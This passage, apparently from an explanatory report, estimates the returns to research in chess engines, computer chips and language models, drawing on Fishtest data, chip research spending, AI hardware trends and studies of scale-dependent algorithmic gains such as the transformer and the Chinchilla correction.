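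For the opposite match, Hippke first tried an old engine, Rebel 6. It lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish, so the result could not show how much weaker it was. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) he therefore compared two versions closer in strength, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute to play as well as Stockfish 13. Over the same eight years, Stockfish's speed on a good desktop processor rose about eightfold, partly because processors had more cores.

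Software therefore contributed five doublings and hardware three, or about 54% a year against 30%. As with solvers, algorithms improved at a rate within a factor of two of the hardware rate. Hippke himself estimated that algorithms explained 50 to 70% of the gain in Elo. The range is wide because the total gain was 631 points in Stockfish's tests against its own earlier versions, but 379 on a rating list with many different engines. He played only fast games, and results may differ for longer ones.

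### Estimating the returns to research

Hippke's experiments measure progress but not the research effort behind it. Erdil and colleagues combined measures of both to estimate r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

Their input is the number of tests that Fishtest completed each day. Their output is a series of 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength, which they converted from Elo into efficiency. A gain of ΔE points multiplies efficiency by exp(ΔE/143), so 99 points count as a doubling. The equation is the one economists use for research in general. With β for 1 − φ, it reads

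(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · F^λ

Multiplying both sides by A^β and adding up over a period from t₁ to t₂ gives

A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = βθ ∫ F(t)^λ dt

The right-hand side is the effort spent over the period, after the penalty for working in parallel. The left-hand side is progress, measured on a scale stretched or compressed so that a unit of effort always produces the same amount. The task is to find the β and λ that make this true.

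Research progresses unevenly, so Erdil and colleagues replaced the constant θ with a random process that mostly yields small gains and occasionally a very large one. They fitted the parameters by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that made the observed history most probable. To measure uncertainty, they repeated the fit on 100 random resamples of the data.

They estimated λ at 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08, and β at 0.48, with a standard error of 0.07. Doubling the number of tests per day would make progress only about 31% faster. If the number of tests per day stays constant, each doubling of Stockfish's efficiency takes about 39% more time than the one before. Dividing λ by β gives r = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the data do not rule out a value of 1.

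The number of tests helped to explain the rate of progress. If testing had no effect, adding it to the model would improve the fit this much by chance about four times in a thousand. In a second check, Erdil and colleagues fitted the model with and without the tests to the first 80% of the data, then used each version to predict the rest. The later results were about 16 times as probable under the version that included the tests. This is modest evidence, and they warn that a different model could overturn it.

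Simply dividing growth rates gives a very different answer. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and tests per day grew 23%, which would make r about 2.4. This method is reliable only when progress has settled into its long-run rate. At r = 0.83, tests growing 23% a year would sustain only about 19% yearly progress, so Stockfish was improving at almost three times its long-run rate. With these values of λ and β, that gap would take three to four years to halve, and longer for each later halving. The launch of Fishtest in 2013 may partly explain the gap, since it suddenly gave developers far more testing.

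### Other software fields

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for four fields with much less data. For each field they had only an average rate of improvement and the number of people publishing papers on the subject, which they used to measure effort. They started with a range of possible values for r, from about 0.03 to 37, and updated it using that single observation. The chess range in the table is calculated from the standard error.

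| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% range | Growth rates divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | about 0.6–1.1 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

The SAT figure can't help explain why algorithms and hardware improve at similar rates, because Erdil and colleagues assumed that they do when calculating it. They combined the time leap experiment's conclusion that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware with the traditional two-year doubling time for chips. Grace's competition data imply a doubling time of a little over three years, which would cut the simple ratio from 4.2 to about 2.5.

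The reinforcement learning estimate tracks how much practice a program needs to learn by trial and error, not how much compute it needs. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the research, puts more weight on chess than on the other four because the chess data are the best.

### Weaknesses of the estimates

In most fields, research effort and efficiency both rise smoothly for decades, and almost any two smooth trends will appear related. In Erdil and colleagues' data on the whole US economy, the number of researchers and the level of productivity have a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data give about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations would. Chess engines provide better data because the number of tests per day rose and fell while efficiency kept rising.

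However, the amount of testing may itself respond to progress, since developers may submit more tests when the engine seems to have a lot of room to improve. The usual remedy is to find something that affects progress only by changing the amount of testing, but Erdil and colleagues found nothing suitable.

The conversion from Elo to efficiency is also doubtful. The constant of 143 matches a rule of thumb that a 1% speed-up adds 1.43 Elo points in longer games. The Stockfish developers recommend this rule only for speed-ups below about 5%, in notes reproduced in *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games at fishtest* (2023). For the 631 points between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, the formula gives an 82-fold gain, but Hippke directly measured a 32-fold gain. Game length may explain some of the difference. If the formula overstated progress by the same proportion throughout,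 r would be about 0.65 instead of 0.83.

The number of tests is a crude measure of research input. A test may take 38,000 games or 134,000, and the longer games use six times as much compute. The count also doesn't distinguish an original idea from a small adjustment to an old one. For the other four fields, counting authors leaves out experimental compute, so if that compute also grew, the true return to labour alone is lower than the table suggests.

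### An evaluation method from shogi

Stockfish's largest single gain came from outside the project. Until 2020 it scored positions with rules that experts wrote by hand and Fishtest tuned. It then adopted NNUE, a small neural network that does the same job on an ordinary processor, developed by programmers of engines for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. NNUE is fast because a typical move changes only a few of its inputs, so the engine can update the previous result instead of starting again.

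Several of the shogi programmers helped bring the method to Stockfish. When the developers added it in August 2020, Stockfish gained 93 Elo points in a 60,000-game test and 89 in a 40,000-game test, according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*. By the formula above, the change was equivalent to almost a doubling of compute. The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates successive versions on the same processor. In its fastest games, the three releases before the change gained between 29 and 51 points each, and Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, gained 168.

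Erdil and colleagues treat this jump as luck in their estimate. The random process in their model allows for large gains, although simulated histories seldom include one this big. The jump came from research by shogi programmers, which Fishtest never recorded. The estimate therefore attributes some of the benefit of that research to Stockfish's own tests or to chance.

The uncounted inputs have grown since then. Stockfish still plays on ordinary processors, but its developers train its networks on graphics processors. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, version 14, released in 2021, used billions of positions from the Leela Chess Zero project. For version 19, released in 2026, the Stockfish team trained on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a Leela network. A count of tests includes the games used to check each new network, but not the compute used to train that network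 or Leela.

### Developers and test games as joint limits

Every improvement to Stockfish needs a developer's idea and enough games to confirm it. The contributors' guide discourages running too many tests at once because they slow each other down. Compute limits progress when many tests are running, but when the queue is short, extra computers help little until someone proposes another change.

Doubling the number of computers with the same developers and ideas would let Fishtest detect gains about 30% smaller than before. Some small improvements that would have been rejected would then be accepted, and automatic tuning could use more of the extra capacity, but neither would replace an idea like NNUE. Adding developers without adding computers would also bring diminishing returns, because their tests would wait in a longer queue.

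This fits a limited ability to replace one input with the other, but the Stockfish record cannot give a value for σ. Tests per day rise when volunteers lend more computers or when developers have more to test, and Erdil and colleagues use this one series for both inputs. The low value of λ is also ambiguous. Doubling the tests may bring only 31% faster progress because developers duplicate each other's ideas, or because the additional ideas are worse. Separating the two inputs would require counts of both active developers and games, ideally from a period when one grew much faster than the other.

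## Computer chips: what drives hardware progress

Chip companies publish what they spend on research, so economists can follow the inputs to hardware progress over decades. The usual measure of output is the number of transistors, or tiny switches, on a chip. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore, who went on to co-found Intel, noticed that this number was doubling every year. He later changed his estimate to every two years, and the pattern became known as Moore's law. The pattern depends on chip makers, who treat it as a target and pay for the research they need to meet it.

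### The research behind each doubling

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated how much research the target had required. They added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 chip-equipment makers, and divided it by the average income of American men with a university degree. The result is the number of people the money could have hired at that income, including the money spent on laboratories and machines.

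From 1971 to 2014 the number of researchers rose 18-fold, while transistor counts kept doubling about every two years. Each doubling therefore took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, and each researcher's contribution to the growth rate halved every ten years.

Research effort doubled about every ten years and transistor counts every two, so the returns to research, r, are about 5. With the continuously compounded rates that the research equation uses, dividing transistor growth of 35% a year by research growth of 6.8% a year gives 5.1. Bloom and colleagues also repeated the calculation with a parallelization penalty of λ = 0.75. This lowers their estimate of β from 0.2 to about 0.15 but leaves r unchanged, because r depends only on the two growth rates.

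An r of 5 is high, but chips still needed more researchers every year to keep up their pace. If the industry had kept its research at the 1971 level, then with λ = 1 and β = 0.2, A^0.2 would have risen linearly from 1 in 1971 to 1 + 0.2 × 0.35 × 43, or about 4, in 2014. The number of transistors on a chip would have grown by a factor of 4^5, or about 1,000, compared with an actual increase of about three million-fold. By 2014 a doubling would have taken about eight years instead of two.

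The largest uncertainty is which research to count, since chip companies also do research unrelated to packing transistors more tightly. In 1970, 75% of Intel's patents were for semiconductors, compared with 8% in 2010. One version of the calculation therefore counts only the semiconductor share of each company's spending. The last column gives r for each version.

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | r |
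|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor share of each company's research | 8-fold | 7.3 |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 5.1 |
| Broad count, with conglomerates and newer memory-chip firms at half weight | 26-fold | 4.6 |
| Intel alone, semiconductor share | 347-fold | 2.6 |

The Intel figure mostly reflects the company's own growth, since Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. The other three range from about 4.6 to 7.3.

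Two possible errors would bias the estimate of r in opposite directions. If the data leave out early companies that later disappeared, research effort grew less than 18-fold and the estimate is too low. If chip makers benefited from research that other industries paid for, such as new materials or better design software, the estimate is too high. Bloom and colleagues could ignore the second error because it would only hide part of the fall in productivity they were trying to show. It matters more here, because if outside research added 3 percentage points to the annual growth of effective research effort, r would drop from 5.1 to about 3.6.

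Transistor counts also measure something different from calculation per dollar. Optimisation solvers running on a single core gained only about 16% a year from new processors after 2001. If research effort kept growing at its average rate, r was only about 2 for users of these solvers.

### Roadmaps and lags

A new generation of chips needs better lithography machines to print the circuits, better chemicals and masks, and design software that follows the new manufacturing rules. Different companies make these, and none gains much by being ready years before the others. In the early 1990s the American chip industry began publishing a shared roadmap, and an international version followed at the end of the decade. The roadmap covered about the next fifteen years, listed what each generation would require, and marked the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet. Equipment makers could then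 plan their research around a known date.

The last edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors came out in 2016, and individual companies now do more of the coordination. TSMC, the largest contract manufacturer, announces its future processes years in advance. It gives the design rules for each process to design-software firms such as Synopsys and Cadence, which adapt their programs before production begins.

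This coordination may explain why hardware improved smoothly while textbook algorithms stood still between jumps. A generation of chips combines hundreds of improvements, so one late improvement seldom holds up the rest, and companies can spend more if they fall behind the target. The steadiness of Moore's law therefore doesn't show that ideas arrived steadily. Some of the 18-fold rise in effort may have been needed to keep to the schedule.

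Manufacturing adds long delays. Engineers usually need two to three years to develop a new chip, and an advanced factory then takes about three months to process each batch of silicon wafers. Building the factory takes several years. Basic techniques take much longer to develop. In the 1980s, researchers began work on extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints finer features with light of a much shorter wavelength, but chip makers did not start volume production with it until around 2019. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that building a data centre that draws a gigawatt of power takes about two years.

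Chips can still double every two years because companies work on several generations at once. Lags matter mainly when demand changes suddenly, because a company can order more of an existing chip long before it can buy a better one.

### Cheaper chips and more chips

During the AI boom, spending on AI chips and their performance per dollar stopped rising together. Epoch AI estimates that companies spent about $3.8 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023, shortly after the release of ChatGPT. By the second quarter of 2024 they were spending about $27 billion a quarter, seven times as much. Over the same period, performance per dollar rose by only about 6% a year.

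Performance per dollar then roughly doubled in a year, as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. Chips take two to three years to develop, so engineers must have started on Blackwell around the time ChatGPT came out or earlier. Money from the boom therefore can't have caused most of that improvement and could only have affected later generations. By the second quarter of 2025, two quarters after its first large sales, Blackwell accounted for about 60% of spending.

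From 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The compute that developers use to train leading models has grown much faster, by a factor of about five a year since 2020. Epoch AI attributes this growth to more chips, longer training runs and better chips, and estimates that training costs have risen by a factor of 3.5 a year. Longer runs add to the cost because using the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much.

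The factors multiply, so we can use their logarithms to divide the growth between them. Spending accounts for log 3.5 / log 5, or 78%, of the growth in training compute. That leaves a factor of 5/3.5, or 1.43 a year, for everything else, close to the measured growth in performance per dollar. The table shows the same split for all AI chips sold, using the quarterly estimates. Its growth rates compare only the first and last quarters, so they differ slightly from the fitted trend of 49%.

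| | Compute per year | Spending per year | Performance per dollar per year | Share from spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training of leading models, since 2020 | 5× | 3.5× | 1.4× | 78% |
| AI chips sold, early 2023 to late 2025 | 3.8× | 2.7× | 1.4× | 75% |
| AI chips sold, early 2024 to late 2025 | 2.9× | 1.8× | 1.7× | 52% |

Most of the growth since 2020 has therefore come from spending, although better chips contributed about half of the growth in sales after the initial surge. The leading developers' compute still grows mainly through spending. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If both companies' chips improve at the average rate, spending supplies about three quarters of their growth in compute. With flat spending, the compute a developer could buy would grow about 1.5-fold a year.

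Performance per dollar also depends on prices, so it is an imperfect measure of technology. Nvidia earns a high margin on its chips, and a change in that margin would look like a change in hardware progress. The estimates use rough production costs for the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, so these chips look cheaper than they would be to an outside buyer. Google's TPU v6e, a chip for neural networks, provided 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's best widely sold chip in late 2025, but some of that difference comes from Nvidia's profit.

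Money is thus a separate driver of progress in both hardware and algorithms. When an AI company's revenue or investment rises, it can hire researchers and rent more compute for experiments within months, which speeds up algorithmic progress. Its spending on compute also raises the income of chip companies, which can then spend more on research and produce better chips some years later. Bloom and colleagues suggest that such demand explains the long rise in chip research. Computers have so many uses that it is worth paying 18 times as many researchers for the same rate of progress.

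Cheaper chips may also encourage people to spend more on compute. But this cannot explain the 2023 boom, when spending rose sevenfold while performance per dollar barely changed. A more likely cause is the success of ChatGPT, which depended on earlier gains in both compute and algorithms.

### Algorithms that improve chips

Hanson also considered the reverse, that better algorithms make each new generation of chips possible. Design software is necessary, since nobody could place billions of transistors by hand. Engineers use SAT solvers to check designs, optimisation programs to arrange circuits, and simulations to adjust the printed patterns for the way light blurs them.

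If chip-design algorithms had been the main limit on chip progress, it should have slowed when improvement in the algorithms slowed. Linear and mixed-integer solvers improved by about 64% a year in the 1990s but only 12 to 22% a year after 2001, yet transistor counts kept doubling. This makes it less likely that better algorithms determined the rate of chip progress, although solvers are only part of chip design and other design programs may have kept improving.

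Individual improvements need to be large or frequent to matter. When performance per dollar grows 49% a year, a one-off gain of 5% equals about six weeks of ordinary progress. A method that produces such a gain in every generation would raise the growth rate by a few percentage points.

AI now does some of the design work. AlphaChip, a Google DeepMind system, learns by trial and error to place large blocks of circuitry so that the wires between them are short and not too crowded. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, Google used AlphaChip's layouts in three successive generations of TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which helps Google make these chips, shipped TPUs with as much computing power as two million Nvidia H100s.

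Google calls its system's chip layouts superhuman, but a group at the University of California, San Diego, reported in 2023 that conventional methods often did as well or better. Google replied that the group had not trained the system on earlier chips, a step its own engineers take. Google's use of the layouts shows that they are good enough for production. Their effect on the finished chip is probably modest, since placing large blocks is only one of many design steps.

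AlphaEvolve takes a more general approach. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that its engineers regularly used the system to improve the next generation of TPUs. One of its circuit designs, which the company described as counterintuitive, went into the chip. The system also took two days to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months.

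Saving months of engineers' time could matter more than improving any one circuit, because chip projects last years and much of that time goes on checking and revising designs. But faster design would not shorten the three months a chip spends in the factory or the years it takes to build a factory, so those delays would soon limit the gain.

Algorithms have probably helped hardware most by changing what chips need to do. Scientific programs often need numbers with 64 binary digits, or bits, but researchers found that neural networks work well with far fewer. A circuit that multiplies 8-bit numbers is much smaller than one for 32-bit numbers, so many more of them fit on a chip. Buyers benefit only after chips support a new number format and programmers have learned to train models with it. According to Epoch AI, new formats have taken three to four years to spread widely.

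The growth of 49% a year leaves out much of this gain. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. A developer who moves from 32-bit to 8-bit training can therefore do four times as many operations with no change in the score. Better chips would take more than three years to provide the same increase at 49% a year. The gain can't be repeated many times, however, because a number needs at least one bit. Whether to count it as progress in hardware or in algorithms is partly a matter of convention, since low-precision training methods and the circuits that run them aren't much use without each other.

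Chips specialised for neural networks bring similar joint gains. The computation in these networks is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, so designers give up flexibility to do that quickly. In April 2026 Google announced separate TPUs for training models and for running them, and TechInsights' *Google Cloud Next ’26* (2026) describes the aim as keeping the chips busy rather than raising their peak speed. Peak speed can greatly understate progress. According to Epoch AI, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw compute behind it grew 2.6-fold. Improvements in memory, software and the links between chips probably explain the difference.

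Specialisation also affects which algorithms succeed. A method that relies on unusual operations may run well on an ordinary processor but very slowly on a chip built for matrix multiplication, so researchers tend to drop it. Hardware and algorithms improve together partly because researchers choose methods that suit the machines they have.

### Could a shared input produce similar rates?

For chips, research effort grew by about 7% a year and r was about 5. Most estimates of r for software are much lower. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 1.25. At that value, if software research had also grown by 7% a year, algorithms would have improved by about 8.5% a year, a quarter of the 35% for transistors. To match chips, software research would have had to grow by about 28% a year, doubling every two and a half years. A common supply of scientists or money, divided between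 the two fields in constant proportions, would not produce that faster growth in software research.

The estimates differ partly because the figure for chips covers all research spending, including equipment, while most of the software figures count only people. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) assumes that human thought makes up 60% of the inputs to chip research, which lowers r from about 5 to about 3 when only the number of researchers doubles. That is still more than twice the typical value for software.

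Research effort in AI is growing so much faster that it more than makes up for the lower returns. In estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, staff at the leading companies grows two- to threefold a year, far faster than chip research has historically grown. Algorithmic efficiency has grown about threefold a year, almost three times as fast as chip performance per dollar on a logarithmic scale. Chip research may also have sped up since 2014, when Bloom and colleagues' data end, but even if r were 5, it would have to grow by about 25% a year for chips to improve as fast as AI algorithms.

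Cheaper computing is a better explanation for the older fields, because compute is an input to software research. Suppose the number of software researchers grows by 7% a year and a dollar buys 35% more experimental compute each year. If the two inputs have equal weight and σ = 1, research effort grows by about 21% a year even when spending on compute stays flat. With r between 0.83, the estimate for chess, and 1.25, algorithms would improve by 17 to 26% a year. That is half to three quarters of the rate for hardware, within the factor of two that Hanson noticed.

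The result depends heavily on the weight of compute in research effort. If compute counts for a third instead of a half, algorithms improve at only 40 to 60% of the hardware rate. In a field where researchers work mainly on paper, cheaper computing adds almost nothing to their effort. This may be another reason so many textbook algorithms hardly improved while chips became far cheaper.

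## Language models: methods that pay off only at large scale

Cheaper computing can also improve algorithms without extra research effort, by making a known method worth using. Image recognition is the best-known example in AI. By 1989 researchers had trained a convolutional neural network, which slides small pattern detectors across an image, to read handwritten digits. Ordinary processors were too slow to train such networks with many layers. Graphics processors, developed for films and video games, were much faster at the multiplications involved, and researchers adapted them to neural networks in the 2000s. In 2012 a convolutional network called AlexNet won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and most of the field switched to neural networks.

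The AI researcher Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases like this, in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than rival ideas. People had the main idea in the 1980s, but the algorithmic gain appears on performance charts around 2012, when suitable chips had become cheap.

OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* gave the first well-known estimate of the progress that followed. It found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Moore's law at its original pace would have made hardware 11 times as efficient over the same period. The estimate is sensitive to small choices. It would have been 30-fold if AlexNet's developers had stopped after 62 passes through the training images instead of 90, with almost no loss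 of accuracy.

The choice of target matters more. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that the estimated pace of progress can vary about tenfold depending on whether the target is easy or hard. An early network can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so algorithmic progress looks slow. It may never reach a hard target, so nearly all the improvement looks algorithmic. They used 124 published models instead of a single target and estimated that compute needs halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. They also noted that some newer designs are better only with more compute. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave a miniature version of a modern image network the same compute as the 1989 digit reader, it performed badly.

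### The 22,000-fold estimate

For language models, the most influential estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, in which Anson Ho and colleagues analysed 231 models. They compared the models by their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next word, on standard text collections such as Wikipedia articles.

Loss falls in a predictable way as developers add training text and parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Ho and colleagues added time to the usual formula:

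loss = A / (N · e^(at))^α + B / (D · e^(bt))^β

N is the number of parameters, D the amount of training text and t the number of years since a starting date. The researchers fitted the other letters to the data. The terms e^(at) and e^(bt) represent better methods as yearly growth in effective parameters and effective text, beyond the actual N and D. Training compute is roughly 6 · N · D, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two rates. If better methods doubled effective parameters every 24 months and effective text every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

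Ho and colleagues' best estimate was that better algorithms doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. A rate of about this size, extended from 2014 to 2023, gives a 22,000-fold gain, but no comparison within the data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. Physical training compute grew about a million-fold over those years, so it accounts for nearly 60% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. They attributed 60 to 95% of the actual falls in loss to larger models and datasets.

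The formula's weak point is its time variable, t. Because compute grew over time, a fixed rate of progress per year cannot be used to distinguish a steady supply of new ideas from one old idea that works better as compute grows. The formula attributed a one-off 7.2-fold gain to the transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, and most of the remaining improvement to the passage of time. Versions in which the exponents could change over time fitted almost as well. Ho and colleagues warned that their extrapolation does not account for scale-dependence.

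Another weakness is the assumption that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. If those with the best methods also trained the largest models, the fit can attribute gains from better methods to scale, or the reverse. In a February 2026 article for Epoch AI, Ho wrote that correcting for this might make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower, a rebuttal he called potentially "quite devastating".

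### Small experiments find small gains

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher chooses which methods to combine with how much compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT took a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and undid its modern improvements one at a time. Each time, they measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss.

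Most changes made little difference. A newer way of encoding each word's position in the text made training 44% more efficient. A newer activation function, the simple operation each unit applies to its input, added 17%. Three common schedules for adjusting the size of the training steps differed by less than 5%.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from four of these changes predicts a 3.55-fold improvement, but undoing all four at once removed only a 1.33-fold improvement. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run worse than a Model T because the engine does not fit the other parts, so a tester would overrate the modern engine.

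They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017, which reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. At this small scale, the transformer with all its improvements needed 7.9 times less compute. Published estimates of the savings from changes they did not test are roughly twofold for mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network works on each word, threefold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Multiplied together, these savings come to about 76-fold, which is about 290 times smaller than the earlier estimate.

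### The transformer's growing advantage

To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 29 million, on the same web text. They subtracted 1.9 from each loss as an estimate of the error no model can avoid, since nobody can predict every next word. What remains falls as a power of training compute:

- for the modern transformer, in proportion to C^(−0.093)
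- for the LSTM, in proportion to C^(−0.067)

Ten times the compute cuts the avoidable loss by about 19% for a transformer and 14% for an LSTM. This small difference compounds with each further tenfold increase in compute.

Setting the two expressions equal shows that, at the same loss, the LSTM's compute must grow as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or 1.39. The efficiency gain is the LSTM's compute divided by the transformer's, so it grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.39. The gains in the first two rows below are the paper's own, though the second relies on the LSTM's fitted line beyond its largest training runs. The last two rows extend the same formula.

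| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | LSTM compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 8 × 10^15 | 7.9 |
| 3 × 10^16 | 9 × 10^17 | 29 |
| 10^19 | 3 × 10^21 | about 280 |
| 10^23 | 10^27 | about 10,000 |

The paper estimates a 77-fold gain at the compute levels of 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer. Other evidence suggests a gain of roughly this size. In one translation test, a 2017 transformer needed 61 times less compute than a 2014 network to perform equally well.

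The comparison counts only arithmetic, so it probably understates the transformer's advantage in time or money. During training, a transformer can process every word of a passage at once, as graphics processors require, while an LSTM has to finish one word before it starts the next.

When a method's advantage grows with compute, using more compute produces measured progress without any new idea. Suppose developers kept using the same transformer while their training compute grew 4.1-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues assume. The transformer's efficiency relative to an LSTM would then rise by a factor of 4.1^0.39, or about 1.7, every year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate a factor of 1.63. If compute grew fivefold a year, as it has for recent leading models, the factor would be about 1.9.

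Only part of that comes from hardware progress. Performance per dollar of AI chips has recently grown by about 49% a year. If spending stayed flat, the same formula would give growth of about 17% a year (1.49^0.39). On a logarithmic scale, that is 39% of the hardware rate, slightly outside the factor of two that Hanson noticed. So the transformer's growing advantage can explain why measured efficiency rises along with hardware, but it can't by itself explain equal rates, let alone efficiency rising several times as fast.

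The measured rate of improvement also depends on the baseline. The same series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers improves by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but has a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer, with no improvement over time. Both figures are correct, but only the second is useful to a developer who already uses transformers and wants to know how much better the methods have become.

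### The Chinchilla correction

A better way to divide a fixed compute budget between a bigger network and more training text also became more valuable with scale. In 2020 OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most additional compute on size. Under their rule, a developer with 1,000 times more compute would use about 155 times as many parameters but only 6.5 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers trained a model called Chinchilla and showed that parameters and text should grow about equally, so each should rise roughly 32-fold for the same increase in compute.

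Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the compute this correction saves. It gives a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.4 at 10^22 and 7 at 10^23. The mistake wasted almost no compute while models were small, which helps explain why it lasted two years. According to a February 2026 post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, exposing it also required many large and expensive training runs. Later studies traced the error partly to the small sizes of the original experiments and partly to avoidable choices, such as leaving some parameters out of the count.

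At 2023 compute levels, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues calculate a total gain of 3,360-fold over an LSTM. Moving from the LSTM to a transformer sized by Kaplan's rule accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. The first two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and the researchers suggest that better data or many small innovations could explain the difference.

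Developers with little compute saw much less of this. The paper estimates that algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade at 10^16 FLOP, compared with 32-fold for hardware under Moore's law. Algorithms and hardware therefore improved at similar rates for small models, but the rates diverged for the companies that were increasing their compute fastest.

The share of scale-dependent methods may be larger still. Forethought points out that the paper treats mixture-of-experts as a fixed twofold gain. Two other studies found that its advantage grows with compute, though they disagree about its size. One estimated a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP.

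### How far the lines stretch

The experiments used far less compute than the scales their conclusions cover. The final runs took three days on eight GPUs of a type released in 2017. Epoch AI notes that the transformer runs stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, so estimates for 10^23 FLOP are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude.

The extrapolation is longer for the LSTM. The LSTM runs ended at around 10^17 FLOP, so only the first row of the table above falls within the tested range. If a 2023 transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is about 1,300 times as efficient, an LSTM would need 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, eight orders of magnitude more than the largest one tested. Nobody has trained an LSTM with that much compute or has a reason to.

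Small errors in the slopes therefore change the estimated gain greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the measured result at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. In 2026, the abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for ICML, a machine-learning conference, gave a total of 6,930-fold, which a later revision halved. In both the revision and the tests, a few scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the estimated gain.

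A steeper line for LSTMs would weaken that claim. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so some of the difference in slope may be due to that difference in effort. Many people similarly believed that an older training procedure was inherently bad for transformers, until better settings closed most of the gap. Some earlier studies also found that network design barely affects the slope, although a study of speech models found the same advantage for transformers.

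The two estimates of annual gains are closer than they seem because they cover different periods. The paper spreads its 3,360-fold gain over 2012 to 2023 and reports 2.1-fold a year. The earlier estimate of 2.8-fold a year comes from a 22,000-fold gain that starts in 2014. Over that shorter period, a 3,360-fold gain is about 2.5-fold a year.

### Better data as a rival explanation

Neither calculation separates better methods from better training text. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that data accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress. His main example is Qwen3, an open model Alibaba released in 2025, which performs far better than Meta's open Llama 2 from 2023 despite having nearly the same design and training setup. He attributes almost all of the difference to data that Alibaba selected or generated to resemble the tasks used to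 test models. He also points to companies that employ experts to write questions and worked answers for AI developers. Two of these companies each had annual revenue of about a billion dollars.

Millidge called his evidence "theoretically just vibes" and proposed training old and new recipes on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a version of this experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public text collection, and they trained small models using combinations of the two. They scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions, mostly multiple choice.

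At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. The 2019 data came only from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while the 2025 data draws on the whole web and uses a classifier trained to recognise useful pages. Together, data and recipe reduced the compute needed 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is less than the 44-fold that multiplying their separate gains would give. The two gains seem to overlap, as Gundlach's team found for improvements in network design.

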